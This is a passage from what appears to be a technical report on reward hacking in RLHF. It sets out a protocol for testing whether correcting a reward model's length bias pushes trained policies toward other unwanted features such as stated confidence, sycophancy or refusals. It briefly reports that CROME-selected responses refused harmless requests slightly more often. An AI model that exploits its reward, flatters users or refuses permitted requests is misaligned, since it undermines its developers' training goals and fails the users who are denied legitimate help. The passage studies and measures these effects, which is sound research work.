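No work in the survey measured confidence in the trained policy's responses, although confidence is one of the features most likely to change with length. A few tracked length or refusals. Responses selected using CROME, a method that trains reward models on rewritten answers, refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than those selected using the original reward model. The survey therefore shows that researchers rarely look for substitution, but it does not show that most corrections cause it.

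### A test for a length correction

The protocol here combines recommendations from Lamparth and colleagues with the calculations for a fixed KL budget.

1. Before training, choose a measure of quality and a list of unwanted features, and state which direction of change would be harmful for each. The list should include stated confidence, sycophancy, refusals and formatting. The quality measure should include open questions with checkable answers and should not rely on a judge that resembles the reward model.

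2. Sample at least eight answers per prompt from the reference policy and score them with the original and corrected rewards. Within each prompt, compute the covariance of every listed feature with both rewards. Dividing the difference between the two covariances by β predicts how the correction will change that feature's drift under weak optimization. Report the standard deviation of both rewards as well.

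3. Train policies on the original reward, on the corrected reward, and on the corrected reward rescaled to the original within-prompt standard deviation, all at the same β. If confidence rises only with the rescaled reward, the extra room for movement is the likely cause. If it rises with both, its correlation with length is more likely. GRPO rescales rewards automatically, so this comparison needs a version without the division by the standard deviation.

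4. Use several random seeds and at least two reference policies from different model families. Three rewards, four seeds and two reference policies require 24 runs, twice as many as in the GRPO length-penalty experiment.

5. Compare the policies' average length, quality and listed features, with margins of error that include variation between seeds. Adjust the margins for the number of features, and then repeat any test that gives a borderline result.

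6. If quality falls, repeat the training with a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction. If a partial correction gives better quality than none, the full one was too strong. If no strength helps, length was probably carrying information about quality, and the developer needs a different correction.

7. Fit the correction again on a second dataset, for example on human choices if the first used a model judge, and check whether the outcome changes.

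Developers who cannot do the training runs can start by using each reward to pick the best of 64 stored answers. This moves the selected answers up to 3.2 nats from the reference policy, which is enough to reveal many shifts. But the test compares the rewards at a fixed KL budget, so it can show an increase in confidence that would not occur in PPO at a fixed β. It also misses behavior too rare to appear among 64 answers, so a correction that passes still needs at least a short training run.
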